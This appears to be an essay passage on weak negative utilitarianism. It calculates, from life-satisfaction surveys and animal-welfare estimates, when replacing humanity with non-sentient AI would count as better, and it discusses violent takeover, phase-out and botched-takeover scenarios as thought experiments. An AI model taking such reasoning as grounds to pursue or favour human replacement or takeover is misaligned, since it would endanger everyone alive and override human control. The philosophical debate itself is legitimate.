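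### Contestabile's calculation

Contestabile puts the neutral point at 5 and gives extra weight to suffering. The weights, based on the surveys by Caviola and colleagues, rise evenly from 1.5 at step 4 to 3.0 at step 0. Steps 0 to 4 then contribute 25.5, 26.3, 31.7, 35.6 and 18.8 units of weighted suffering, for a total of 137.9. Happiness comes to 97.3 units, so suffering makes up 58.6% of the combined total.

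This is the strongest published case that a weak negative utilitarian need not count replacement as a loss. It uses data from almost the whole world and fairly modest weights. On average, each unit of suffering counts 2.15 times, which is above the break-even rate of 1.5. A person with these weights should prefer a painless replacement if the human future resembles 2005 to 2011.

However, Contestabile doesn't conclude that humanity should cease to exist. He mentions two serious objections: most people seem to prefer a life of moderate suffering to not existing, and happiness may predominate in the future even if it doesn't now.

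His calculation also depends on the neutral point. If it is 4, tripling the weight of every unit of suffering still leaves more happiness than suffering, 166 units to 100. With his average weight of 2.15, suffering outweighs happiness only if the neutral point is above about 4.7.

Contestabile considers a related objection from MacAskill, who argues that suffering may not truly dominate the lives of people slightly below the midpoint. Contestabile replies that if we leave out mildly bad lives, we should also leave out mildly good ones. By his weights, suffering then still predominates. Counting only steps 0 to 2 and 8 to 10, for example, gives 83.5 units of suffering and 58.8 of happiness. But this reply assumes that step 5 is neutral. If the neutral point is 3, step 5 is as far above it as step 1 is below it, and leaving out the steps around 5 would remove many good lives.

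### Where is the neutral point?

MacAskill's evidence for a low neutral point is thin. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Grilo's *Global life satisfaction distribution* (2022), he mentions only two small studies that address the question directly. Respondents in Ghana and Kenya put the neutral point at 0.6, and a British study placed it between 1 and 2. MacAskill tentatively suggests that about 10% of people have lives below neutral.

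That suggestion is less optimistic than the two studies. In the Gallup data, 8.9% of people chose steps 0 to 2. So if one person in ten has a bad life, the neutral point is about 3 and the break-even rate is about 17. If the neutral point were between 0.6 and 2, the rate would be between 57 and several hundred.

Grilo calculates that 6.37% of people rate their lives below a neutral point of 0.949, but this figure is probably too high. To estimate how widely ratings vary within each country, he uses the 95% confidence interval of the average. His formula divides by 0.95 where it should divide by 1.96, which roughly doubles the estimated variation. In the Gallup distribution, only the 1.7% of people on step 0 are below 0.949.

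The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies well-being, tested whether people's neutral point depends on the question they are asked. In a pilot survey, it asked 128 people in Britain where they would put themselves on a life satisfaction scale if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied. The average answer was 5.3, and 69.5% chose exactly 5. It also asked 79 of these people at what level their lives would stop being worth living for them, ignoring any effect on others. The average answer was 1.26, and nearly half chose 0.

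Other researchers have found a similar gap. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects the results, several of them unpublished. The last column below shows what each answer would imply if it applied to the Cantril ladder.

| What people judged | Sample | Neutral point | k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | about 500 |
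| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 | about 150 |
| How much length of life to trade for quality | 75, UK | 2.00 | 57 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 | 32 |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 | 29 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 | 27 |
| When they are as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 | 1.04 |
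| When an extra year is minimally acceptable | 101, probably UK | 6.05 | 0.42 |

The average of all eight is 2.82, which would make the break-even rate about 20. But it combines answers to different questions, so it may not be the right answer to any of them. Even a small change in wording can affect the answers. People put the level at which they would rather be alive than dead at 2.49, but the level at which an extra year would be "minimally acceptable" at 6.05. Respondents may have taken "acceptable" to mean the standard a decent life should meet, which is well above the point where they would prefer to die.

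Contestabile argues that MacAskill and Caviola's team describe different neutral points. *Hedonic neutrality* is the level at which happiness and suffering balance, while *existential neutrality* is the level at which a person is indifferent between living and not existing. Someone who suffers more than she enjoys may still want to live because she thinks not existing would be worse. So even if most people would want to live on step 2, it doesn't follow that people on step 2 are happy.

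This distinction matters a great deal to a utilitarian who counts only experiences. People may want to go on living because they fear death, hope for improvement or are attached to a project, even if their lives don't feel good on balance. The Happier Lives Institute gives other reasons for caution about its pilot. Respondents may have imagined a low level of satisfaction as temporary, or felt that it was wrong to call any but the most miserable life not worth living. The low answers are therefore poor evidence of where suffering starts to exceed happiness.

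Fear of dying does not seem to explain all of these estimates. People who compared policies that save lives gave a neutral point of 2.39, close to the 2.54 given by people who compared policies that save others from non-existence. If fear of dying had lowered the first figure, we might expect a larger difference.

But the answer of 5.3 does not show where hedonic neutrality lies either, because being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with your life is not the same as feeling neither good nor bad. A woman who wanted to be a surgeon but works in a shop may be dissatisfied with her life yet enjoy most of her days. Dupret and Plant suggest that this difference could reconcile the results. People may say that life is worth living down to about step 2 because they expect to feel happy on balance at any level above it. The neutral point for a hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in happiness,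 would then be about 5 on a happiness scale but about 2 on a life satisfaction scale.

Contestabile thinks otherwise. He cites research by Gallup and by psychologists that links ratings below the midpoint to stress, dissatisfaction and negative emotions, and he says that people often treat even step 5 as negative. This evidence is relevant, but a link with negative emotions shows only that people on the lower steps feel worse than people higher up. To find hedonic neutrality, researchers would have to record the feelings of people on each step and see where bad feelings start to outweigh good ones.

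The pilot used a life satisfaction scale instead of the ladder. Contestabile reports that people who answered both questions in one survey scored about half a point higher on life satisfaction, on average. If that difference also holds near the middle of the scale, a satisfaction score of 5.3 corresponds to 4.8 on the ladder, which raises the break-even rate from 1.04 to about 1.9. Contestabile's average weight of 2.15 would still favour painless replacement. But most people in the pilot answered 5, which would correspond to 4.5 on the ladder and a break-even rate of 2.7. At that rate, his average weight would favour continuation.

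The two simplest choices of neutral point, 5 and 0, both have awkward consequences for decisions about saving lives. Dupret and Plant note that if the neutral point is 5, extending the life of anyone who stays below 5 does harm. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony could not be bad. Any point in between avoids both results, but Dupret and Plant see no clear theoretical reason to choose one over another.

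Someone who is unsure where the neutral point is should average the happiness and suffering that each candidate implies, not the candidates themselves. Suppose she thinks that 1.26 and 5.3 are equally likely, and that a step represents the same amount of welfare in either case. The expected happiness is about 247 units and the expected suffering about 42, so the break-even rate is about 5.9. Averaging the two neutral points would give 3.28 and a break-even rate of about 11, so with an exchange rate of 8 she would wrongly reject a painless replacement.

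### Suffering that people have already weighed

Using ladder ratings risks the same double counting as using the judgements about skipping a whole life, because people have presumably weighed the bad parts of their lives before choosing a step.

Suppose one person has 70 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and another has 40 of happiness and 20 of suffering. Both give suffering three times the weight of happiness when they rate their lives, so the first rates her life 40 units above neutral and the second 20 units below. If a weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of 3 knew how much happiness and suffering each person had, she would subtract 90 units of weighted suffering from 110 of happiness and get +20. If she started from the ratings instead and tripled the negative one, she would get 40 − 60 = −20. She would then favour replacement, even though her own values favour continuation,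 because she had counted the extra weight on suffering twice.

If everyone already weighs suffering exactly as a weak negative utilitarian does, she should add up the ratings without extra weight. A painless replacement is then better only if the neutral point is above the average rating of about 5.3. Without his weights, Contestabile's calculation would give 97.3 units on the good side and 64.1 on the bad side.

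One of Contestabile's own arguments suggests that this problem is real. Participants in the Caviola studies gave similar answers about people and about time within a life. He infers that the extra weight they gave to suffering reflects how people experience it, rather than a moral judgement about how to treat the suffering of others. If he is right, people probably already apply this weight when they rate their own lives, so his calculation counts it twice.

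He could defend himself by citing the Caviola study, in which participants wanted about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one when the feelings were mild and equally intense, although everyone in the imaginary world would have judged equal amounts of both to cancel out. Participants seem to have given unhappiness more weight than the people in that world would have. But 1.6 is so close to the break-even rate of 1.5 that neither the surveys nor the ladder data are precise enough to show whether continuation or replacement is better at a neutral point of 5.

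The ratings may also give suffering too little weight. People may forget bad hours, or get used to chronic pain and stop taking it into account. If a person with 40 units of happiness and 20 of suffering gives them equal weight, she rates her life 20 units above neutral, and none of her suffering enters S. A weak negative utilitarian who weights moments would count all 20 units of suffering. For that utilitarian, the break-even rates in the ladder table are too high, for the same reason that subtracting suffering within whole lives raised the rate earlier. Double counting and hidden suffering therefore bias the comparison in opposite directions, and we don't know which bias is larger.

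### Unequal steps and missing people

So far each step on the scale has counted as the same amount of welfare. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, 56.2% of participants said they used the life satisfaction scale this way. Participants also rated height and income, which have known sizes. The steps for height were fairly even, with averages of 138 cm for a score of 0, 169 cm for 5 and 197 cm for 10. The steps for income were very uneven, with 0 at about £12,000, 5 at £33,000 and 10 at £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half. That may only mean that an extra pound matters less to someone who is already rich, but people might compress the upper half of a well-being scale too. If the steps above 5 were twice as large as those below it, the break-even rate at a neutral point of 5 would double to 3.

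*A Happy Probability* (2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that any inequality between steps, or difference in how people use the scale, is too small to change many practical conclusions. This supports comparisons between averages more than it supports estimates of H/S, which can depend heavily on a few people at the bottom. Suppose the neutral point is 3, but lives on step 0 are 30 units below it instead of 3. Only 1.7% of people are on step 0, yet the break-even rate would fall from 17 to about 4.

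The ends of the scale are also hard to imagine. In the pilot, 34.4% of participants took a score of 10 to mean the most satisfied any human could be, while 42.2% took it to mean the most satisfied they themselves could become. In an online discussion of *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, one commenter preferred most of their worst days after therapy to most of their best days before it. Before therapy, they could not have known how satisfied they might become. The commenter also questioned whether the worst life on a scale has to be worse than not existing. If it doesn't, even a neutral point of 0 could be too high.

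The surveys probably miss some of the people who suffer most. Contestabile lists people in extreme poverty, homeless people, people with severe illness or disability, and people displaced by conflict. These groups add up to 2.5 to 2.6 billion people, about 31% of humanity, but this counts many people more than once. Gallup also reaches some of them, since its interviewers visit homes in poorer countries. Contestabile accepts that nobody knows how large the bias is, and does not adjust the 58.6% for it.

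If 5% of humanity were missing from the data and all of these people would place themselves on step 1, the break-even rate would fall from 1.5 to 1.1 at a neutral point of 5, from 5.0 to 3.4 at a neutral point of 4, and from 57 to 30 at a neutral point of 2. Even an omission this large would change the rate less than moving the neutral point by one step.

Children are missing from these data too. Gallup interviews nobody under 15, and Contestabile knows of no representative worldwide survey that gives an average for younger people. Researchers who study children under 11 mostly measure how often the children have good and bad feelings, and he thinks there is no credible way to convert those frequencies to a scale from 0 to 10.

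## The transition, the length of the future, and animals

The break-even rates from the surveys assume that replacement would be painless, that future lives would resemble present ones, and that only humans count. Dropping the first assumption usually changes the rate very little, but dropping either of the others can change it by a factor of several.

### What counts as transition suffering

Transition suffering (T) includes only the suffering that the replacement adds. Examples are the terror of people who see the end coming, the pain of injuries, the grief of those who briefly outlive their families, and the hunger and disease that follow when hospitals and food supplies fail.

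The pain of dying in the transition only partly adds to total suffering, because each person dies once in either future. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them "horribly and before their time" (Mogensen, 2023, *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). A violent death therefore adds suffering only if it is worse than the death it replaces. Suppose a man dies in an attack at 40 instead of slowly from cancer at 75. The pain of the attack belongs to T and the pain of the cancer to S, and the break-even rate depends only on the difference between them.

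The happiness he would have had between 40 and 75 belongs to H. Including it in T would give it the wrong weight, because a weak negative utilitarian multiplies everything in T by k. At an exchange rate of 5, she would count 10 units of lost happiness as 50.

We also need to decide what to compare the replacement with. Mogensen considers the argument that extinction at a given moment is never much of a tragedy, because if humanity had escaped, the same cause would probably have destroyed it soon afterwards. He answers with the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a young pedestrian killed by a bus. To see what she lost, we should imagine her life without the accident, not a life in which she survives the crash but dies of her injuries a few weeks later. Similarly, we should compare extinction with a future in which its cause is absent but as much of actual history as possible stays the same.

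This is harder when the cause is already part of history. Mogensen mentions a person who dies after years of illness, and further warming that past emissions have already made inevitable. AI may be similar. A future in which machines able to replace humanity exist but don't replace it could be much worse for people than one in which nobody ever built them. Comparing replacement with the future without the machines measures what humanity would lose to AI. But someone choosing whether to resist a replacement already under way needs to compare it with the future in which the machines exist, and that may give a lower break-even rate.

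### Three ways humanity could end

If the end is sudden and painless, like the one R. N. Smart imagined, T is zero because nobody has time to be afraid and nobody is left to grieve. People now alive lose all their remaining happiness and escape all their remaining suffering.

A violent takeover has the same effect on H and S, but T could be very large. Critics of negative utilitarianism often stress violence. Knutsson, for example, quotes Ord's charge that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". A weak negative utilitarian would support violent means only if the suffering they caused were small enough compared with the suffering they prevented.

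Humanity could also disappear gradually if people stopped having children. Mogensen discusses such a case from the philosopher Nils Holtug, and Knutsson thinks Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind when he writes of people stepping down in favour of happier successors. People now alive would live out their lives, so H and S would include little beyond the lives of people who are never born. T would include the sorrow of those who wanted children and the loneliness of the last generation, though machines might provide food and medical care to the end. T would be larger if governments or machines prevented births by force.

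A person who thinks ordinary human life is good even after giving suffering extra weight will prefer a phase-out to a sudden end, provided the phase-out adds little suffering. If she thinks ordinary life is bad after that weighting, she will rank a painless sudden end higher, because a phase-out lets such lives continue for decades. Many people will see that ranking as a reason to reject her view. In practice, she could not count on a painless end, and any attempt to bring one about could turn violent.

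### How the transition compares with the future

To compare T with the rest of the future, we can measure it in years of humanity's ordinary suffering. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last N more years, with h units of happiness and s units of suffering in each, and that the transition causes as much suffering as t ordinary years. Then H is hN, S is sN and T is st, so

k* = hN/(sN − st) = (H/S)/(1 − t/N).

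The table shows the break-even rate when H/S is 4.

| Years humanity would otherwise last (N) | t = 2 | t = 10 | t = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 8 | None: replacement is always worse |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 | 4.04 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.001 | 4.004 | 4.02 |

A t of 2 might suit a voluntary phase-out, with N counting only the years of human life that never happen. A t of 53 represents a horrific takeover in which everyone suffers constantly for a year, at ten times the usual intensity. If people ordinarily spend 19% of their waking time in an unpleasant state, as the American telephone survey found, that year contains about 53 years' worth of ordinary suffering. Someone who gives extra weight to severe suffering should use a larger t, doubling it, for instance, if she thinks a unit of terror matters twice as much as a unit of everyday unhappiness.

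Even so, the transition raises the break-even rate by less than 10% whenever the future is more than 11 times as long as t. With H/S at 4 and t at 10, a person whose exchange rate is 5 will reject replacement because of the transition only if humanity has less than 50 years left. The limit is about 17 years for an exchange rate of 10, and 410 years for a rate of 4.1, which is so close to the break-even rate that a small increase in the break-even rate can lead her to reject replacement.

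Humanity's future may be far longer than any of these. In his paper on the weight of suffering, Mogensen cites Toby Newberry's estimate that, even on conservative assumptions, the expected number of future people is 10 billion billion billion. That is more than a billion billion times the number alive today, so the suffering of one generation would hardly affect the total. People who argue for preventing extinction often rely on the same comparison when they say that the deaths of everyone alive would be a small part of the loss compared with all the people who would never be born.

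The future could also be short. Ord, whom Mogensen quotes, believes that humanity's current level of risk cannot last more than a few centuries, after which people will be either much safer or extinct. But N is an expected length, so a small chance of a long future can make it large. With a 99% chance of 20 more years and a 1% chance of 10,000, the expected length is about 120 years. At t = 10, the break-even rate is then about 4.4, compared with 8 if humanity were certain to last only 20 years.

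If humanity has only 20 years left, the reason is probably some other disaster, which would bring fear and violence too. Replacement would prevent that suffering, so it belongs to S. If the other disaster were exactly as bad as the transition, the two would cancel out and the break-even rate would return to 4. The harm of the transition is therefore the strongest reason against replacement when the human future would be short and would otherwise end gently.

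### Will human lives get better?

If the future is long, the ratio of happiness to suffering in later centuries matters much more than the ratio today. Suppose humanity would last 1,000 years, H/S is now 4, and happiness stays constant. The break-even rate for a painless replacement is about 7.3 if suffering halves after the first century and about 2.1 if it doubles. A transition that caused ten years' worth of ordinary suffering would raise the first figure only to 7.4.

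Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect human lives to improve, citing falling violence, growing cooperation, and gains in knowledge and many measures of well-being. As people solve more basic problems, they may devote more resources to mental health. Genetic design or virtual reality might also improve both ordinary lives and the worst ones.

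But Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report that subjective welfare has recently stayed level or risen very little, and that mental health problems have become more common. The worldwide average on the Cantril ladder has also barely changed since 2005–2011. Better health and less violence improve H/S only if people feel better as a result, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that living conditions have improved.

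The future could also contain much more suffering than the present. Knutsson cites a historian's judgement that the torture methods of the late twentieth century cause much more intense pain than earlier ones, and he expects future methods to be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that people who settle other planets might take wild animals with them, or create huge numbers of digital minds to work for them without caring whether those minds suffer. They also warn that some people might create minds designed to suffer, out of sadism or as a threat.

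Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think good outcomes are more likely. Future people might share our considered values or care about quite different things, but they are unlikely to want exactly what we consider terrible. Those who care about the welfare of others will therefore probably put more resources into creating happy minds than sadists put into creating miserable ones. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but that would not apply to minds that people design. These minds could still suffer as a side effect of their work, even if nobody intended cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit they do not know how happy or unhappy working minds would be by default.

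Extreme futures can dominate the calculation even when they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and a 1% chance of one with no happiness and 4,000 units of suffering. The break-even rate for a painless replacement is then about 1.3, compared with 4 if the first future were certain. Moving another percentage point from the first future to one with 20,000 units of happiness and no suffering raises the rate to about 4.7. Surveys of people alive today provide almost no evidence about the probability of either extreme future.

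### What extinction-risk research concludes

Most research on extinction risk assumes that humanity's survival is good or gives no exchange rate between happiness and suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future with almost no value, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid one. If a weak negative utilitarian's exchange rate makes Flourishing negative, a higher chance of survival makes the future worse in expectation by her values.

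Brauner and Grosse-Holz call a view "disvalue-focused" if it treats preventing bad things as much more important than creating good ones. They say that how disvalue-focused a view is strongly affects whether survival looks good, and conclude that human expansion into space would have negative expected value only on relatively strongly disvalue-focused views. But they do not say how strong the focus has to be, so someone with an exchange rate of 3 or 10 cannot tell whether her view qualifies.

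They also argue that even people with such views have reasons to want humanity to survive. If humans disappear, another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space and cause more suffering than humans would. Human descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Both arguments are weaker against non-sentient succession. The successors add no suffering of their own by definition, and they might keep other settlers away if they were powerful enough. They might also be able to relieve suffering elsewhere, though being non-sentient would not make them want to.

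If humanity continues, people can also change course later, when they know more about how much happiness and suffering to expect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this advantage small. In their model, if the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% probability, being able to decide later against settling space is worth about 0.07. People wise enough to stop a bad expansion would probably have managed the expansion fairly well anyway, while cruel or indifferent people would go ahead with it.

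*The Future Might Not Be So Great* recommends shifting some effort from preventing extinction to reducing "quality risks", the risks that future beings will suffer or have little happiness. A weak negative utilitarian would prefer this work to replacing humanity with non-sentient AI if it can remove much of the suffering and keep the happiness.

### Adding animals

Counting animals can change the verdict. Suppose that humans would have 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and that a painless replacement would also end farming. If farmed animals would have had 1 unit of happiness and 4 of suffering, H rises from 8 to 9 and S from 2 to 6, so the break-even rate falls from 4 to 1.5.

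| What the replacement changes | Happiness lost | Suffering removed | k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life ends | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Human life and farming end | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| The same, but people would soon have given up farming | 8.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Human life and farming end, and wild animals spread | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The second row assumes that replacement would end farming for good. This is reasonable, since machines don't eat meat, but they might keep farms for some other purpose. If people disappeared suddenly, many billions of farmed animals might starve unless the machines fed them or killed them painlessly, and this suffering would count as part of T.

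In the third row, people stop farming animals after a tenth of the future has passed, so only a tenth of the animals' happiness and suffering counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think animal farming is more likely than not to shrink substantially or end, because people may extend moral concern to animals and because plant-based or laboratory-grown meat may become cheaper. But they note that meat consumption per person has been growing for more than 50 years.

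In the last row, wild animals return to the land people used, adding 2 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Replacement then reduces total suffering by only 1 unit and total happiness by 7. If the wild animals added more than 6 units of suffering but still only 2 of happiness, replacement would be worse at every exchange rate.

### How bad are farmed animals' lives?

Experts disagree about the welfare of farmed animals, most sharply about chickens raised for meat. Knutsson reports scores from the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10.

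| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Dairy cows | 4 | 0 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |

American farmers raised nearly 9 billion meat chickens in 2007, compared with about 320 million laying hens, so the disagreement about meat chickens affects the total far more than the agreement about hens. Mogensen describes a study in which about 28% of meat chickens were in some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter, and 3.3% could hardly walk. But Norwood and his co-author Jayson Lusk point out that meat chickens have plenty of food and water, and that only about 5% die before slaughter. Mogensen suspects that if these chickens' lives are not worth living, they are only slightly below the threshold.

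*The Animal-Welfare Levy* (Espinosa and Treich, 2024) shows that economists who add up everyone's welfare would tax meat if the animals' lives are not worth living and subsidise it if they are. But a weak negative utilitarian who weights moments cannot rely on whether a life is good on balance. A chicken with a score of 3 might enjoy eating and scratching in the litter but spend many hours in pain, and the utilitarian would have to count those hours separately.

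### Attempts to add up human and animal welfare

Kyle Fish has published a rough estimate that combines humans with the most common farmed animals. It multiplies the number of animals by how strongly each can feel compared with a human, and by how good or bad its life is within that range. There are more than four farmed chickens for each person. Fish gives a chicken about a third of a human's range and places its life halfway to the worst possible for a chicken. He places the average person's life 60% of the way to the best possible for a human. Four chickens therefore contribute about 0.66 units of suffering (4 × 0.332 × 0.5), compared with 0.6 units of happiness for one person.

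On these figures, the suffering of chickens alone outweighs all human happiness. The break-even rate for a painless replacement that ended farming would be about 0.9, so even a classical utilitarian would prefer replacement. Fish also counts other farmed animals, including fish and shrimp, and concludes that total welfare may be negative and falling. He says that leaving out shrimp would greatly weaken the result but not change its sign.

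The result depends heavily on how much animals count relative to humans. *Weighing Animal Worth* points out that if animals were given a third of their current weight, the total would stay roughly flat instead of falling, and that other plausible inputs would make it positive and rising. If only chickens are counted, cutting their weight to a third raises the break-even rate from 0.9 to about 2.7. Fish defends his weights as the best available but says they are too uncertain to support confident conclusions.

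Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people take today's mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals into space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with 10,000 times fewer neurons than a human counts for a ten-thousandth of a human by the first method but a hundredth by the second, which is enough for the suffering of small wild animals to outweigh human happiness. Neither method has enough support to settle whether such a future would be good.

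### Wild animals

Wild animals are so numerous that their welfare could outweigh everything else. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, for each human there are about 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Many species produce far more young than can survive. A cod may produce a million, most of which die almost at once. If the pain of dying exceeds whatever pleasure these animals have had, nature may contain more suffering than pleasure. But animals that die so young may be barely conscious, and may not live long enough to suffer much.

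Mogensen considers the view that some human lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. That would let an optimist disregard the insects, and perhaps the chickens. But a weak negative utilitarian with a fixed exchange rate has to reject this view, so for her enough insects with slightly bad lives will outweigh any given amount of human happiness.

It is also unclear whether replacement would increase or reduce the number of wild animals. Human extinction might not affect them directly. An engineered virus, for instance, would be unlikely to kill distantly related species. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* therefore argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on whether the event that caused it would also destroy nature. Humans have so far reduced wild animal populations, mainly by destroying habitats. Mogensen cites average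 declines of 28% for land vertebrates and 22% for marine vertebrates over about forty years.

If the machines left most of the Earth alone, wild populations could recover. If they covered it with power stations and factories, few wild animals might survive. If suffering predominates in nature, a recovery makes replacement worse and a collapse makes it better. If happiness predominates, the effects are reversed. Humans might also have learned to do more for wild animals, which they already help on a small scale with vaccines, and replacement would lose that benefit unless the machines continued the work. Over the next billion years, the brightening Sun will threaten all life on Earth, and whether animals survive may depend on whether someone with advanced technology chooses to protect them.

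### When replacement fails

Replacement might not go as planned. Suppose humanity's future would contain 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the transition would add 4 units of suffering. If a botched takeover left survivors whose descendants would have 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, happiness would fall by 70 units and total suffering would rise by 4, so the outcome would be worse at every exchange rate between the two. The successors might also suffer even though everyone believed they felt nothing, or they might create digital minds as tools without caring about their welfare, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn a misaligned AI could. Even a 5% chance that such minds would have 400 units of suffering adds 20 expected units, as much as replacement was supposed to prevent.

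## Lives that are good for the people in them but count against the world

Classical and weak negative utilitarians disagree about a painless replacement only when the ratio of happiness to suffering in the human future, H/S, lies between 1 and the weak negative utilitarian's exchange rate, k. Both prefer replacement if the ratio is below 1, and both want humanity to continue if it is above k. If k is 10, many of the survey estimates fall in the range where they disagree, including 4.3 from the American telephone interviews and 1.5 from the Cantril ladder with a neutral point of 5.

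Suppose the human future consists of ten people, each with 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. The units measure how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's own well-being, which Ord thinks is the only scale on which the weak view is coherent. A classical utilitarian values each life at +6. A weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering six times the weight of happiness values it at 8 − 12, or −4. On the weak view, each life therefore makes the world worse, even though each person is 6 units better off for living and nobody else is worse off.

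### The worse-for-everyone argument

Ord bases his main objection to negative utilitarianism on this conflict. He imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in order to gain 10 units of happiness, measured by their effect on well-being. Each person would gain 5 units overall. But at an exchange rate of 3, where suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so a weak negative utilitarian would have to prevent it. Ord adds that the objection also works at lower rates if the example is changed. At a rate of 1.5, people could accept 5 units of suffering for 7 of happiness. Each would gain 2 units, but the trade would be worth 7 − 7.5 = −0.5 per person.

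Continuing to live is the same kind of trade, since people accept the bad parts of their remaining lives for the sake of the good parts. If every remaining life contains more happiness than suffering, sudden replacement is worse for everyone now alive, but a weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering enough extra weight still prefers it.

The objection is weaker against a voluntary phase-out, since it is hard to say that replacement is worse for people who never exist. Ord suggests that some sympathy for negative utilitarianism may come from the thought that preserving a happy life is good but adding one isn't. Someone who accepts a phase-out but objects to a sudden end to humanity may hold that view instead of giving suffering extra weight.

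Real lives also differ from one another. In the earlier example of 100 people, 95 had 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering each, and five had the reverse. A painless end would be worse for the 95 and better for the five. At a rate of 3.5, a weak negative utilitarian prefers that end only because of the five, since she values the other 95 lives at +950 in total. At a rate of 5, Ord's objection applies in full, because she would prefer replacement even if the five had never existed and every life was good for the person living it.

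The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö makes a similar point about a single patient in *Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?* (2015). As Knutsson (2016) explains in a reply to Ord, if doctors saved the patient, the rest of her life would contain 100 more units of happiness than of suffering, but the total falls to −1 once suffering gets extra weight. For instance, this would happen with 150 units of happiness and 50 of suffering if each unit of suffering counted 3.02 times as much as a unit of happiness. The weighted total implies that the doctors should let her die even though her life is worth living, and Tännsjö thinks this cannot be right.

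Ord also writes that, on negative utilitarianism, a mother's death would be roughly as good as removing all her suffering and letting her live in constant bliss. That comparison doesn't fit the weak view. Suppose her remaining life contains 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts six times as much as a unit of happiness. Her death then raises the total from −4 to 0, while removing her suffering raises it to +8. Knutsson adds that the death would only be less bad than the alternative, as when someone puts down a moose that a car has hit.

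Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* that a person's life often helps others far more than its own suffering makes the world worse. This is a good defence of saving one patient, but it doesn't apply to humanity as a whole, because H and S already include every human whom a life might help. Only benefits to animals or other non-human minds could still change the conclusion.

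### What the replies do to the break-even rate

Ord supports his argument with everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson and Vinding both answer that people in these examples may not be trading suffering for happiness. A healthy person may not suffer at the gym, and exercise prevents illness later. Knutsson offers a clearer example, in which someone lets a medical company make her briefly ill so that she can buy champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He finds it reasonable to advise her against it.

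*Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, a blog post, objects that this kind of reply overlooks why people value pleasure. Suppose a friend would love a play she has never heard of, and would otherwise spend a pleasant evening at home. Telling her about it spares her no suffering and might make her run for the bus, but most of us would tell her. A weak negative utilitarian can agree because she counts the pleasure, but for the same reason she can't dismiss the trade of 5 units for 10, where Ord stipulates that the happiness is real. The reply about gyms affects only the amounts. k* is higher if the discomfort of exercise isn't suffering, since S is then smaller, and lower if much of what we call happiness is only relief, since H is then smaller.

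A better reply is to measure feelings by their intensity instead of their effect on well-being, as Vinding suggests. Knutsson points out that suffering can then be worse than an equal amount of happiness is good, both for the person who feels it and for the world. If suffering counts three times as much as equally intense happiness, people who accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness are worse off, so preventing the trade no longer conflicts with anyone's interests.

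This reply leaves k* unchanged if H and S are amounts of feeling. But it means that no life can be good for the person living it but bad for the world. At a rate of 6, a life with 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering is now bad for the person living it. If she says she is glad to be alive, a weak negative utilitarian has to either tell her she is mistaken or adopt her exchange rate. Vinding notes that classical utilitarians face the reverse problem, since people might refuse 5 units of intense suffering even for 10 units of equally intense pleasure.

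Knutsson's other suggestion is that nothing is good or bad *for* anyone, and that there are only mental states and moral claims about which of them to reduce or promote. Ord's objection then fails, because an outcome can't be worse for everyone if nothing is ever worse for anyone. This view also leaves the break-even rate unchanged. However, someone who accepts it can no longer object that replacement would harm the people whose lives it ends, and has to object on other grounds.

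Popper's remark that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain suggests a different limit. Each person may balance her own happiness against her own suffering, and so may accept Ord's trade, but other people's happiness can't make up for a life that is bad on the whole. If all lives are good, humanity should continue. But if even one life is bad on balance and replacement would prevent it painlessly, replacement is better however happy everyone else would be. People who reply to Ord in this way protect individual choices but give up weak negative utilitarianism.

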